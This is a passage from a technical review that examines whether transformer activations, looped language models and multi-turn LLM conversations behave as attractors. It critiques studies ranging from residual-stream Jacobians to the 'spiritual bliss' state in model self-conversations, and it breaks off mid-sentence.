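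Their other experiment was closer to a test of attraction. They laid a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, over the plane formed by the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activations varied most. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's activation with the one at a grid point and followed it through the later layers. They expected the activations to return to the normal path.

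The activation recovered best after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23. Moves at layer 0 often left it far from the normal path. Recovery was even worse after moves at layer 31, though hardly any layers remained in which it could have happened. The abstract nevertheless places the "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers, which might include layer 7 but not 15 or 23.

All the moves used one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They were also drastic, because each replacement discarded whatever the original activation held outside two of its 4,096 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large changes may not show how the model responds to subtler ones. The experiment suggests that the middle layers partly undo large changes in two dimensions, which would be contraction, but a single sentence is weak evidence even for that.

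### What happens to a small disturbance

A Jacobian describes the effect of a small change, so it avoids some of these problems. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated one for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For layer k it is

J_k = I + ∂f_k/∂h

where the identity matrix I represents the activation passing through unchanged and the second term represents what the layer adds.

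About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which means that the layers rotate disturbances as well as stretching or shrinking them. This alone isn't evidence of special structure, since on average about 99% of the eigenvalues are complex in a matrix of the same size made of normally distributed random numbers. Every layer also had some eigenvalues with an absolute value above 1, and in the middle layers of Llama the share was 17–30%.

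Such eigenvalues would mean instability at a fixed point, but the test doesn't work when the rule changes at each step. Suppose that layer A turns (x, y) into (2y, 0) and layer B turns (x, y) into (0, 2x). Both layers have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice would erase any disturbance. But applying A and then B turns (x, y) into (0, 4y), so a disturbance in y quadruples with every pair of layers.

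Fernando and Guitchounts therefore also multiplied the Jacobians together, to see how a disturbance in the first layer affects the last. They summarised the product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect. In Llama, the effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 for the whole stack, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so training produced most of this narrowing.

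They then tested what the narrowing depends on. Each Jacobian has a non-normal part, which can amplify disturbances in ways that its eigenvalues don't show, as in layers A and B. When they removed this part but kept the eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from about 7 to 45. When they instead replaced the part with random numbers of the same overall size, the rank rose to 216. The narrowing therefore depends on the particular structure that training gives the non-normal part.

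Narrowing can occur without contraction. A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate, and a disturbance in those directions can still grow. The trained non-normal parts increased the overall size of the combined Jacobian by several orders of magnitude.

Two choices limit these results. The calculation gave each layer only one token, so attention had no other tokens to draw on, even though much of what a transformer does is move information between tokens. The eigenvalues also came from the average of 1,000 Jacobians, and an average of matrices can have eigenvalues that none of the matrices has. For example, the matrices that turn (x, y) into (2y, 0) and into (0, 2x) have only zero eigenvalues, but their average turns (x, y) into (y, x) and has eigenvalues of 1 and −1.

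### Describing the motion with one or two numbers

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, reduced each document's activations to two numbers at each layer. One measures how far the document's average activation lies from that of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The other is the effective number of directions in which the activations of its tokens vary. They compared 8 trained models with 156 untrained ones and fitted a rule of motion to each group.

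The trained models all moved into the same small region within the first few layers and stayed there. Near the centre of that region, differences between their paths shrank by about 1.1% per layer (uncertainty range roughly 0.5% to 3%). At that rate, a difference would shrink by about a third over 40 layers. In the untrained models, differences grew by about 2% per layer.

This is the clearest comparison of contraction in trained and untrained transformers among these studies, but the fit assumes that the average motion depends on a document's position and not on the layer. Song and colleagues argue that layers usually act on different positions, so position captures most of the differences between layers. If so, the fit can't show that the layers follow a common rule. Two documents could also have the same two numbers but very different activations, so contraction in those numbers doesn't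 imply contraction of the whole state.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, used a single index borrowed from brain research. It combines long-range correlation over time with variation in how closely the units' rhythms align. Time is counted in generated tokens, so the index describes how activity changes as the model generates text, not as it passes through the layers. GPT-2-medium, an older language model, generated 256 tokens 15 times in each of five conditions. The index averaged 0.41 for reasoning prompts, −0.19 for the same prompts when the model chose words very randomly, and −0.58 for repetition. It averaged 0.17 and 0.19 for reasoning prompts after two kinds of damage to the model.

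Only the difference between reasoning and random word choice remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The published means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a t-value of about 7.9, but the paper reports 2.48, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The index may depend as much on the text a model writes as on how the model processes it. Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20–23 but recorded from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Within one forward pass, later blocks can't affect earlier ones, so the damage could change the recordings only by changing the text that the model wrote. In recordings from blocks 1 and 4 alone, one of the damaged models scored higher on the index than the intact one, 0.44 against 0.20.

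### Concepts as attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) noticed that prompts on the same subject produce similar activations in certain layers, even when the prompts share few words. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom formed one cluster and questions about Star Wars formed another. They propose that the layers up to that point act as contractions towards an attractor for each concept. In practice, they usually compute the "attractor" by averaging the activations of a set of prompts at the chosen layer.

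Clusters can form without contraction. If every layer pushed the Star Wars prompts further from the Tolkien prompts and left the distances within each group unchanged, a plot rescaled to fit the page would show two clusters getting tighter, although no two activations had moved closer together. The layer at which clusters are clear also varies, from 18 for literary works to 24 for fictional worlds and 27 for natural languages. The remaining layers keep changing the activations, so the states don't stay at the supposed attractor.

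Chytas and Singh also fitted a mathematical model to the clusters, in which a single map, h → Mh + t, acts repeatedly on the prompts' initial activations. They required this map to be contractive. Every contractive map has exactly one attractor, so the fitted model would have one whatever the data. The fit also compares only the final states with the real activations at the chosen layer, not the intermediate states.

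*Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound* (2026) uses the same branch of mathematics and calculates attractors for networks trained on two-dimensional data. The transformer's attractor partly matched its training data, while the residual networks' attractors matched theirs poorly. But an iterated function system can apply its maps endlessly and in any order, whereas an ordinary transformer applies each layer once, in a fixed order. The transformer may therefore never reach the attractor when it runs normally.

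When Chytas and Singh subtracted the average activation for toxic text at layer 16, the toxicity score of Llama 2 7B's rewritten comments fell from 71.6 to 37.7. A method that needs matched pairs of toxic and harmless sentences lowered it to 39.5, though it kept slightly more of the original wording. But subtracting a vector can change a model's output whether or not the model's layers contract towards that vector. A direct test would be to push an activation away from the average in many directions and see whether the next few layers bring it back.

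### Tokens that cluster

There is a theorem about convergence through depth, but it concerns the tokens of one text and a much simplified transformer. Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues treated tokens as particles on the surface of a sphere. Each token i moves along the surface towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights

wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

Here xᵢ is the position of token i, and β controls how strongly each token's average is weighted towards nearby tokens. If all the tokens start within one half of the sphere, they eventually merge into a single point, because each token moves towards an average that includes the others, which draws those at the edge of the group inward. Random starting positions almost always meet this condition if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

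The theorem assumes that every layer has the same very simple attention weights, that tokens also attend to later tokens, and that there is no second operation after attention. Reversing the sign of what attention adds would push the tokens apart. The theorem also treats depth as continuous and endless, whereas in a finite number of layers the tokens may not merge. The angle a between two tokens shrinks at a rate of 2w sin a, where w is the weight each gives the other. Suppose they start 90 degrees apart and a layer counts as one unit of time. With β = 1, w starts at 0.27 and they have almost merged well before layer 32. With β = 9, w starts at about 0.0001, and after 32 layers they have moved less than half a degree closer.

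Tokens don't seem to merge in trained models. In the region where Song and colleagues' trained models settled, a document's tokens still varied in about 117 effective directions. Many of the untrained models with small initial weights drifted towards collapse, so clustering may describe a tendency that training has to counteract more than it describes how a trained model works.

### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

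In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention has the same form as one update of a modern Hopfield network, a version of Hopfield's memory network with continuous values. If the network stores patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, its update replaces the state s with a weighted average of them:

s′ = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·s) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·s)

Attention compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each available token. It returns an average of vectors called values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. If the values are the same as the keys, this is exactly the Hopfield update, with the query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns.

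Repeating the Hopfield update never raises the network's energy, so the state settles, but a single update may still leave it far from where it would settle. In a one-dimensional network that stores +1 and −1, the update is s′ = tanh(βs). With β = 2, a state of 0.1 moves to about 0.20 after one update and 0.94 after five, approaching an attractor at about 0.96. With β = 0.5, the update has the same form, but its only attractor is 0, midway between the patterns, so repeating it would erase the memory.

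Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update can bring the state very close to the nearest pattern when the patterns are far enough apart. Attention can then retrieve one item almost exactly. But the keys are computed from the current text, so the item comes from that text, whereas Hopfield's original network stores its memories in the weights. A transformer also adds the result to the residual stream instead of replacing the state with it. Each layer computes its own keys and therefore has its own energy function, so a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's.

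## What changes when a network's layers are looped?

Because a looped model repeats one block of layers, it follows the same rule at every step, unlike an ordinary transformer. If h is the activation, F the block and e the encoded prompt, each loop computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

Since e also stays constant while the model processes a prompt, the loop is an autonomous system, like a recurrent network with a constant input, and the concepts of fixed points and stability apply to it literally. But the state h has to include the activations of every token in the prompt. A single token's activation doesn't evolve autonomously until the activations of earlier tokens have settled, because attention keeps bringing in their changes.

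### Networks defined by their fixed point

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, did away with the number of loops altogether. The output of a deep equilibrium model is a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

where x is the input and f is the block. One way to find z* is to apply f again and again. As *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes, this works from any starting state if f is contractive, and the number of steps depends on how strongly f contracts and how difficult the input is. Bai and colleagues instead searched for a z at which f(z, x) − z is zero. According to *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021), they used Broyden's method, which estimates slopes from the steps it has already taken.

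Suppose f(z, x) = 0.5z + x and x = 1. Applying f repeatedly from z = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the fixed point z* = 2. A solver can find z* without repeating all these steps, because f(z, x) − z is 1 at z = 0 and 0.5 at z = 1, and a straight line through those two values reaches zero at z = 2. Training doesn't have to retrace the steps either. For any x, z* = 2x, so a small increase in x raises z* by twice as much, regardless of how z* was reached. This calculation uses only the end state, so training memory doesn't grow with the number of steps.

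The solver in a deep equilibrium model can find unstable fixed points, as can the search for fixed points in trained recurrent networks. If the solver succeeds, the model's output is therefore a fixed point but not necessarily an attractor.

Bai and colleagues also proved that a wide enough loop with shared weights can reproduce any deep network. For a network with three layers, the loop holds the activations of all three side by side. At each step, it computes the first layer's activations from the input, and those of the second and third from the previous step's activations in the layer before. After three steps all the activations are correct, and further steps don't change them. If they are disturbed, they return to the correct values within three steps, so the result is an attractor. One can therefore describe any feedforward calculation as settling into an attractor, so we learn little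 about how a network works from that description alone.

*Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that on vision tasks, networks that repeat a block with shared weights can use less computation and be more accurate than deep equilibrium models, which solve for a fixed point.

### Running an autoencoder in a loop

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers z, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the image from z. It normally runs once. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, fed the rebuilt image back into the encoder over and over:

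z(t+1) = E(D(z(t)))

This loop often has attractors, although nobody trained the network to have them. Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages contraction. It often penalises large weights, and training on noisy images makes the network less sensitive to small changes. A short z also limits how much variation can get through. If there are several attractors, the contraction can only be local.

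They trained 30 autoencoders on collections of small images, with between 2 and 512 numbers in z. They ran the loop from training images until it converged, then decoded the result. In networks with 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors tended to reproduce particular training images, and the networks were worse at rebuilding new ones. Networks with a longer z had attractors that were less like any single training image. In one network that they followed through training, every starting point led to the same attractor at first. The number of attractors then rose and levelled off along with the error on new images.

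These attractors are a useful summary of what a network has stored in its weights, but they don't explain how it processes an image, because the network never runs the loop in normal use.

### Four looped language models

Looped language models repeat layers as part of normal use. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four such models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They ran each model for 128 loops, many more than in training, and measured how far each layer's activation was from its value in the last loop.

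| Model | Layers in the loop | Usual loops in training | Receives the prompt again at every loop | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | no | no |

Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama (an ordinary Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one) approached a fixed point within a few loops, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's steps became small, but small steps don't guarantee convergence to a fixed point. For example, if the step at loop t has length 1/t, the hundredth step is only 0.01 long, but the next hundred steps in the same direction cover about 0.69 in total.

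When the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it also reaches its own, giving the same output on every loop. Suppose the first of a block's two layers turns h into 0.5h + 1 and the second turns h into 0.5h + 4. If the block starts at 6, the first layer gives 4 and the second gives 6 again. The state is 6 at the end of every loop, even though it alternates between 4 and 6 from layer to layer. Blayney and colleagues call these cyclic fixed points, and they show that each layer's attention pattern must also settle as its input does.

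In several of the models, one pass through the loop resembled a full pass through an ordinary transformer. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer's attention spread over earlier tokens and compared this profile with that of a similar model without loops. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, but −0.24 for Huginn. Huginn settles, yet its correlation was lower than that of Ouro, which doesn't settle, so settling doesn't determine whether a loop works like an ordinary transformer.

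Whether a model's states settle does seem to matter when it runs for more loops than it did in training. Ouro's attention profile changed in later loops, and earlier work had found that extra loops made its answers worse, whereas Huginn's performance stayed level or improved. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe another practical difference in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. A looped model normally stores information about earlier tokens separately for each loop, but if its states have settled, the information from the last loop should be able to replace the others. This substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's collapsed.

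### Why the prompt has to come back

Input injection means supplying the prompt again at every loop. Blayney and colleagues tested its effect on untrained 12-layer models with several arrangements of normalisation, the operation that rescales activations to a standard size. None of the models was stable without injection. Adding it stabilised most of them, but not those with Ouro's arrangement.

In one model without injection, the state grew without limit, so each loop's contribution became tiny by comparison. The model appeared to converge because the angle between successive states shrank almost to zero. For example, a state that grows from length 100 to 101 in the same direction has moved by 1, but the angle between the old and new states is zero.

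Injection also keeps the answer dependent on the prompt. A contractive loop that received the prompt only as its starting state would converge to the same state for every prompt. A loop with several attractors could avoid this, as Hopfield's memory network does, but it would need a suitable attractor for every possible answer.

To explain the effect on stability, Blayney and colleagues write the loop as

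x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + R(x(t), e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state x carries over, B brings in the prompt e, and R is what attention and the other nonlinear operations add. Without injection, the old state carries over unchanged, so the spectral radius of A is 1. With injection, A is part of a learned matrix, and the usual random starting weights give A a spectral radius below 1 in wide networks. After training, the spectral radius was 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 for Huginn.

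If we ignore R, an error d in the state becomes Aᵗd after t loops. With a spectral radius of 0.48, an error in the direction that decays most slowly shrinks to 23% of its original size after two loops, 5% after four and about 0.3% after eight. With a spectral radius of 1, that error never shrinks, and if each loop also adds the same term Be, the state keeps growing.

But R contains most of what the transformer block does, and the stability of the full loop depends on both A and the slope of R. In one dimension, if A is 0.48 and the slope of R is 0.7, the multiplier is 1.18 and errors grow. If A is 1 and the slope of R is −0.5, the multiplier is 0.5 and errors shrink. So neither value of A is enough to determine whether a model is stable.

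The linear account fails altogether for models that normalise the residual stream, as Huginn and Ouro do. Suppose that a loop multiplies a state of length 1 by 0.24 and then rescales it to length 1. Every such state comes out unchanged, so errors never shrink, even though the spectral radius of A is 0.24. Blayney and colleagues warn about this when they report Huginn's value of 0.24. Huginn does settle, but that value can't explain why.

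An experiment on small versions of Parcae is better evidence that the carry-over matters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number, set it to values from 0.25 to 1, trained each model with up to 16 loops, and then ran it for up to 128. At 0.25, the model's attention profile and predictions stayed steady. At 1, the residual stream kept growing, the attention profile drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the number of loops used in training.

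Training also affects convergence. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by over 25% when training traced errors back through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it traced them back through only the last two.

### Orbits and drifts

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, which starts each calculation from a random state. They reported that the final state did not depend on the starting state, which is stronger evidence of an attractor than convergence in a single run. But they also found tokens whose states never settled. Some orbited, and others drifted steadily in one direction.

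Blayney and colleagues later counted these cases across the GSM8K test questions. Without a system prompt (instructions placed before the question), only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. Geiping and colleagues had made their plots of orbits using a long system prompt that describes Huginn as a careful and deliberate thinker. With that prompt, the share was 0.14%. Replacing it with the same number of meaningless padding tokens gave 0.05%, so the prompt's length doesn't explain the whole increase. Even with the long prompt, fewer than 3% of questions contained a token that failed to settle. The retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

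These figures depend on what counts as settling. Blayney and colleagues compared the state after each loop with the final state and counted a token as settled if at least 90% of the comparisons had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so an orbit that stayed within 18 degrees of its final state would have counted as a fixed point. They chose the thresholds by looking at trajectories and warn that the exact percentages vary with them, though non-settling tokens remained rare at the other settings they tried. Large orbits seem to be rare in Huginn, but we can't tell from these counts how common small ones are.

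Tokens that do settle take different numbers of loops. Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as settled once its activation changed by less than 2% per loop. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly correlated (0.14) with the number of loops it took to settle.

### Does the motion compute anything?

When a looped network's state circles on its way to an answer, the circling may help compute the answer, or it may be a byproduct that delays it. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) looked for evidence of both in two small looped networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Near a correct solution, the slowest part of FPRM's motion flipped back and forth at almost every step, while HRM's spiraled, turning about 4 degrees per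 step.

Their mathematics shows how one slow oscillation can hold up everything else. Let u be the oscillating part of the error and v the rest:

u(t+1) = −0.9u(t)

v(t+1) = 0.5v(t) + u(t)

By itself, v would halve at every step and fall from 1 to below 0.01 in seven steps. But u keeps disturbing v, and u shrinks by only a tenth at each step. If both start at 1, v takes 41 steps to fall below 0.01 and stay there.

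Park and Rusch tested this in the real networks. When a network was close to its solution, they halved or removed the oscillating part of its state once, then let the network run normally. The rest of the state changed as the linear equations predicted, and the network settled sooner by about the predicted amount. In FPRM, removing the effect of the slowest part lowered the median settling time from 218 layer applications to 162. The decoded answer did not change, so at this late stage the oscillation only delayed settling.

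The result was different when Park and Rusch intervened earlier in the calculation. Repeatedly halving FPRM's back-and-forth motion before its answer had stabilised lowered final accuracy by 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing the same amount of motion in a direction that did not oscillate lowered it by 1.1 points (0 to 2.8), which was not a statistically clear effect. They conclude that the oscillation can support reasoning early on. This is plausible, but the first interval covers most of the second. The experiment also used a Sudoku network, so it doesn't show that the orbits in Huginn compute anything.

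### Stopping at equilibrium

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) makes the convergence that Blayney and colleagues observed part of the model's design. In its attractor models, an ordinary transformer produces an initial output. A second, usually smaller, network then refines this output repeatedly, stopping when the change falls below a set amount or after a maximum number of steps. As in a deep equilibrium model, a solver speeds up the search for the end state, and training uses only that state.

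The second network adds the original proposal back at every step. With this addition, 99.7% of tokens converged within the permitted number of steps, and perplexity was 34.1. In a version that received the proposal only at the start, 12.4% of tokens converged and perplexity was 51.9. A deep equilibrium model of the same size had a perplexity of 42.2 and needed 14.6 steps on average, compared with 8.4 for the second network.

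Larger attractor models predicted text better than ordinary transformers and Parcae models of the same size, and took 25–31% less computation to train than Parcae. An attractor model with 770 million parameters had mixed results against a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and twice as much training text. The attractor model did better on two of the four measures, but its perplexity on held-out text was slightly worse, 12.09 compared with 11.95. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad nonetheless say that it outperforms the transformer.

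An attractor model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of a set of hard Sudokus and 93.1% of a set of mazes. A version with 7 million parameters solved only 54.3% of the Sudokus and 46.7% of the mazes, while an earlier looped network of that size solved 74.7% and 85.3%.

In the language models, training also made the loop largely unnecessary. The first network learned to produce initial outputs close to the equilibrium, the attractor after which these models are named. A single refinement step was therefore enough for the best results, and performance dropped only slightly without any refinement. The equilibrium seems to have been useful mainly as a target during training.

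### Is a settled answer a right answer?

A fixed point can be a wrong answer, because the definition requires only that another pass through the loop leave the state unchanged. Hopfield's network could similarly settle into patterns that nobody had stored. Training can make correct answers attractors for the examples it covers, but it doesn't guarantee this for new examples.

FPRM stops when its state settles. In Park and Rusch's tests, it eventually stopped on every Sudoku, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong, so settling did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

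Their own network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), uses a different test for whether it has settled and can stop. By design, the numbers in each token's state can rotate together in pairs without affecting the output, and the test ignores this rotation. QRR stopped on 98.0% of the Sudokus and was right on 99.9% of those. Its accuracy on the whole set was 97.9%, so it was wrong on almost all the puzzles where it never settled. QRR's advantage over FPRM largely disappeared on one set of mazes, where 1.5% of the answers on which it stopped were wrong, compared with 1.8% for FPRM.

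A looped network can also give correct answers without its state settling. When Park and Rusch allowed QRR only a single rotation shared by all tokens, it still solved 91.3% of the Sudokus, although its state never met the stopping test. Huang and colleagues found that language models trained with a fixed number of loops had less settled states than models trained with varying numbers, but predicted text better when run for that fixed number. They say it is still contested whether looped models should learn fixed points at all.

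## Do generated text and conversations settle into attractors?

A looped model repeats one rule before it answers, and every language model repeats one rule while it writes, adding one token to the text at each step. As long as the text keeps growing, no state can recur, because each is one token longer than the last. If the model reads only a sliding window of the last L tokens, the state keeps the same length:

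(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) → (x₂, …, x_L, y)

Here y is the new token, and the model computes its activations from the window alone.

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so each window has exactly one successor. Because the number of possible windows is finite, a model that never stops must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat itself from then on. Observing a cycle therefore proves very little by itself.

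With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, there are about 10^16,042 possible windows, so the guaranteed cycle could take an extremely long time to appear. A short cycle is more informative, but even a short cycle is an attractor only if nearby texts lead into it. Suppose the window holds one word, "yes" always leads to "no", and "no" always leads to "yes". This cycle attracts other text only if a word outside it, such as "maybe", eventually leads to "yes" or "no".

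### Random sampling

Most models in everyday use choose each token at random, according to its probability. With a sliding window, the text is then a Markov chain, a system whose current state determines only the probabilities of the next one. If every token always has some chance of selection, the model can get from any window to any other in L steps. No region of text is permanent, and the probabilities approach the same long-run distribution from every starting text. (Many sampling settings exclude very unlikely tokens, which could make a region permanent after all.)

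In such a chain, the closest thing to an attractor is a region that the chain takes a long time to leave. Suppose that after each message, an ordinary conversation has a 5% chance of turning mystical and a mystical one has a 0.1% chance of turning ordinary. After 60 messages, about 94% of conversations will be mystical. A mystical stretch lasts 1,000 messages on average, so someone who reads only 60 could easily think it is permanent.

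If most conversations that open with "Hello!" end up in the same state, we know where that opening tends to lead, but not whether a conversation would return to that state after being disturbed. To find out, someone has to disturb a conversation that is already there.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences and then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The models included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each round's input was only the latest version, so that version was the system's whole state. The researchers generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable, which removed much of the randomness.

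They found a cycle with a period of two, in which each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. To measure this they used

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A perfect cycle would score 1, so the texts alternated between two groups of similar wordings without repeating exactly. One sentence about the US Senate kept switching between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection".

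The period of two probably comes from the instruction to change the wording. If a model must change its most likely wording, it will produce the second most likely, and when it must change that, it will return to the first. When Wang and colleagues also supplied the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the period became three. Reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth, also produced cycles of two. Later work by Tacheny, summarised in Ko and Geiping's (2026) *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, suggests that the prompt strongly influences whether repeated rewriting converges or wanders.

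Wang and colleagues also disturbed the process, by editing 5% of the text after every round:

| Edit after each round | τ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting at random | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.62 |

The cycle also persisted under random changes of prompt and model. Of these studies of generated text, this one comes closest to testing whether text returns to a cycle after a disturbance, and it suggests that the cycle persists despite small changes of wording. But the edits came at every round, so the text had no undisturbed rounds in which to recover. A single edit followed by several normal rounds would have shown whether the text returned to its old pair of wordings or settled into a new pair.

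### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model in May 2025, described a stranger pattern. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages that were mostly empty space.

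Anthropic supported this with word and emoji counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, on average 96 times, and "eternal" in 99.5%. The folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5%, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic gave no rule for deciding when a conversation had entered the state, so the exact share it meant by "most" is unknown. Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic gave it only for the talk of consciousness.

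The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or role in these tests, sometimes a harmful one. This is better evidence of an attractor than the open-ended conversations, because the model reached the state from very different starting points. But the researchers didn't test whether conversations return to the state after being pushed out of it. When the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual material appeared. The state may therefore depend partly on the copies being unable to stop.

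Ko and Geiping summarize Scott Alexander as suggesting that each copy reflects a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. Jake Eaton similarly calls it a feedback loop in *Claude Finds God*, his interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish. If each message were 10% more rapturous than the one before, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as rapturous as the opening message. This could explain why conversations leave ordinary talk, but such growth is unstable and would have to level off before the result could be an attractor.

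### The same experiment with other models

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models, running five 60-message conversations for each. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned each stretch of 14 messages to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them.

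If none of the first four models' 20 conversations left the region during the last 30 messages, the chance of leaving is probably below 0.5% per message. The average stay would then be longer than 200 messages, which is long for a conversation, though again nobody tried to interrupt one.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt. I don't think their results support this. Three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the state, so the model clearly matters. The main conversations also shared an opening, "Hello!", and a prompt that told each copy it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, with complete freedom. For attractors in the brain, Khona and Fiete required that a constant input not favour one candidate state over others, and this prompt may well favour talk about being an AI.

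*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) also claims to find an attractor state, in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models report experiences after prompts that direct them to attend to their own processing. Part of its evidence is that the models described this state in unusually similar ways, but that doesn't show convergence, because similar prompts can produce similar answers without it.

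Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style. They then subtracted each topic's average so that the remaining differences would reflect the model more than the topic. The debates started in a shared region and ended in regions that seemed specific to each model.

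Their main score for this separation is weak evidence. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the first model's own spread. This works out as

S = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A

where W_A and W_B are the two models' spreads and D is the distance between their centres. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign of separation and report that every model passed. But S is above 1 whenever W_B or D is above zero, and two models with identical end regions would score 2. The published scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, with four of the eight below 2. Better evidence comes from their repeated runs, which ended in comparable regions with different random seeds, and from conversations without assigned sides, which also separated by model.

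When different models debated each other, each tended to move towards its partner's usual region. Claude Haiku moved relatively little and GPT-4.1 nano moved easily. Because the partner influences the model throughout the debate, these results show how a model responds to a lasting input, not whether it would return to its usual region after that input ended. To test for return, one could replace Claude Haiku with a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano halfway through.

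### Drifting personas

Developers train a chatbot to behave as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, but the chatbot may gradually stop doing so over a long conversation. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study in which LLaMA 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues studied what makes a model drift from its assistant character. They measured drift along a direction in the model's activations that tracks how closely it keeps to that character, and used the content of 15,000 user messages to predict the model's position along this axis in its next reply. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and how-to instructions kept the model in character. It drifted when users asked it to reflect on its own processes or describe its experience, disclosed emotional vulnerability, or requested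 creative writing in a particular voice.

Persona drift therefore depends heavily on what the user writes. A model may stay in character through 50 coding questions because the questions keep it there, so its steadiness isn't evidence of an attractor. When two copies talk to each other, each copy's reply is the other's next prompt. Messages about the model's own nature cause drift, and the copies keep sending them to each other. This fits the feedback explanation of the bliss state, though *The Assistant Axis* predicted drift from users' messages, not from a second copy's.

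### Chaos in chains of thought

Small differences between two texts may also grow. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how quickly two nearby trajectories separate or converge:

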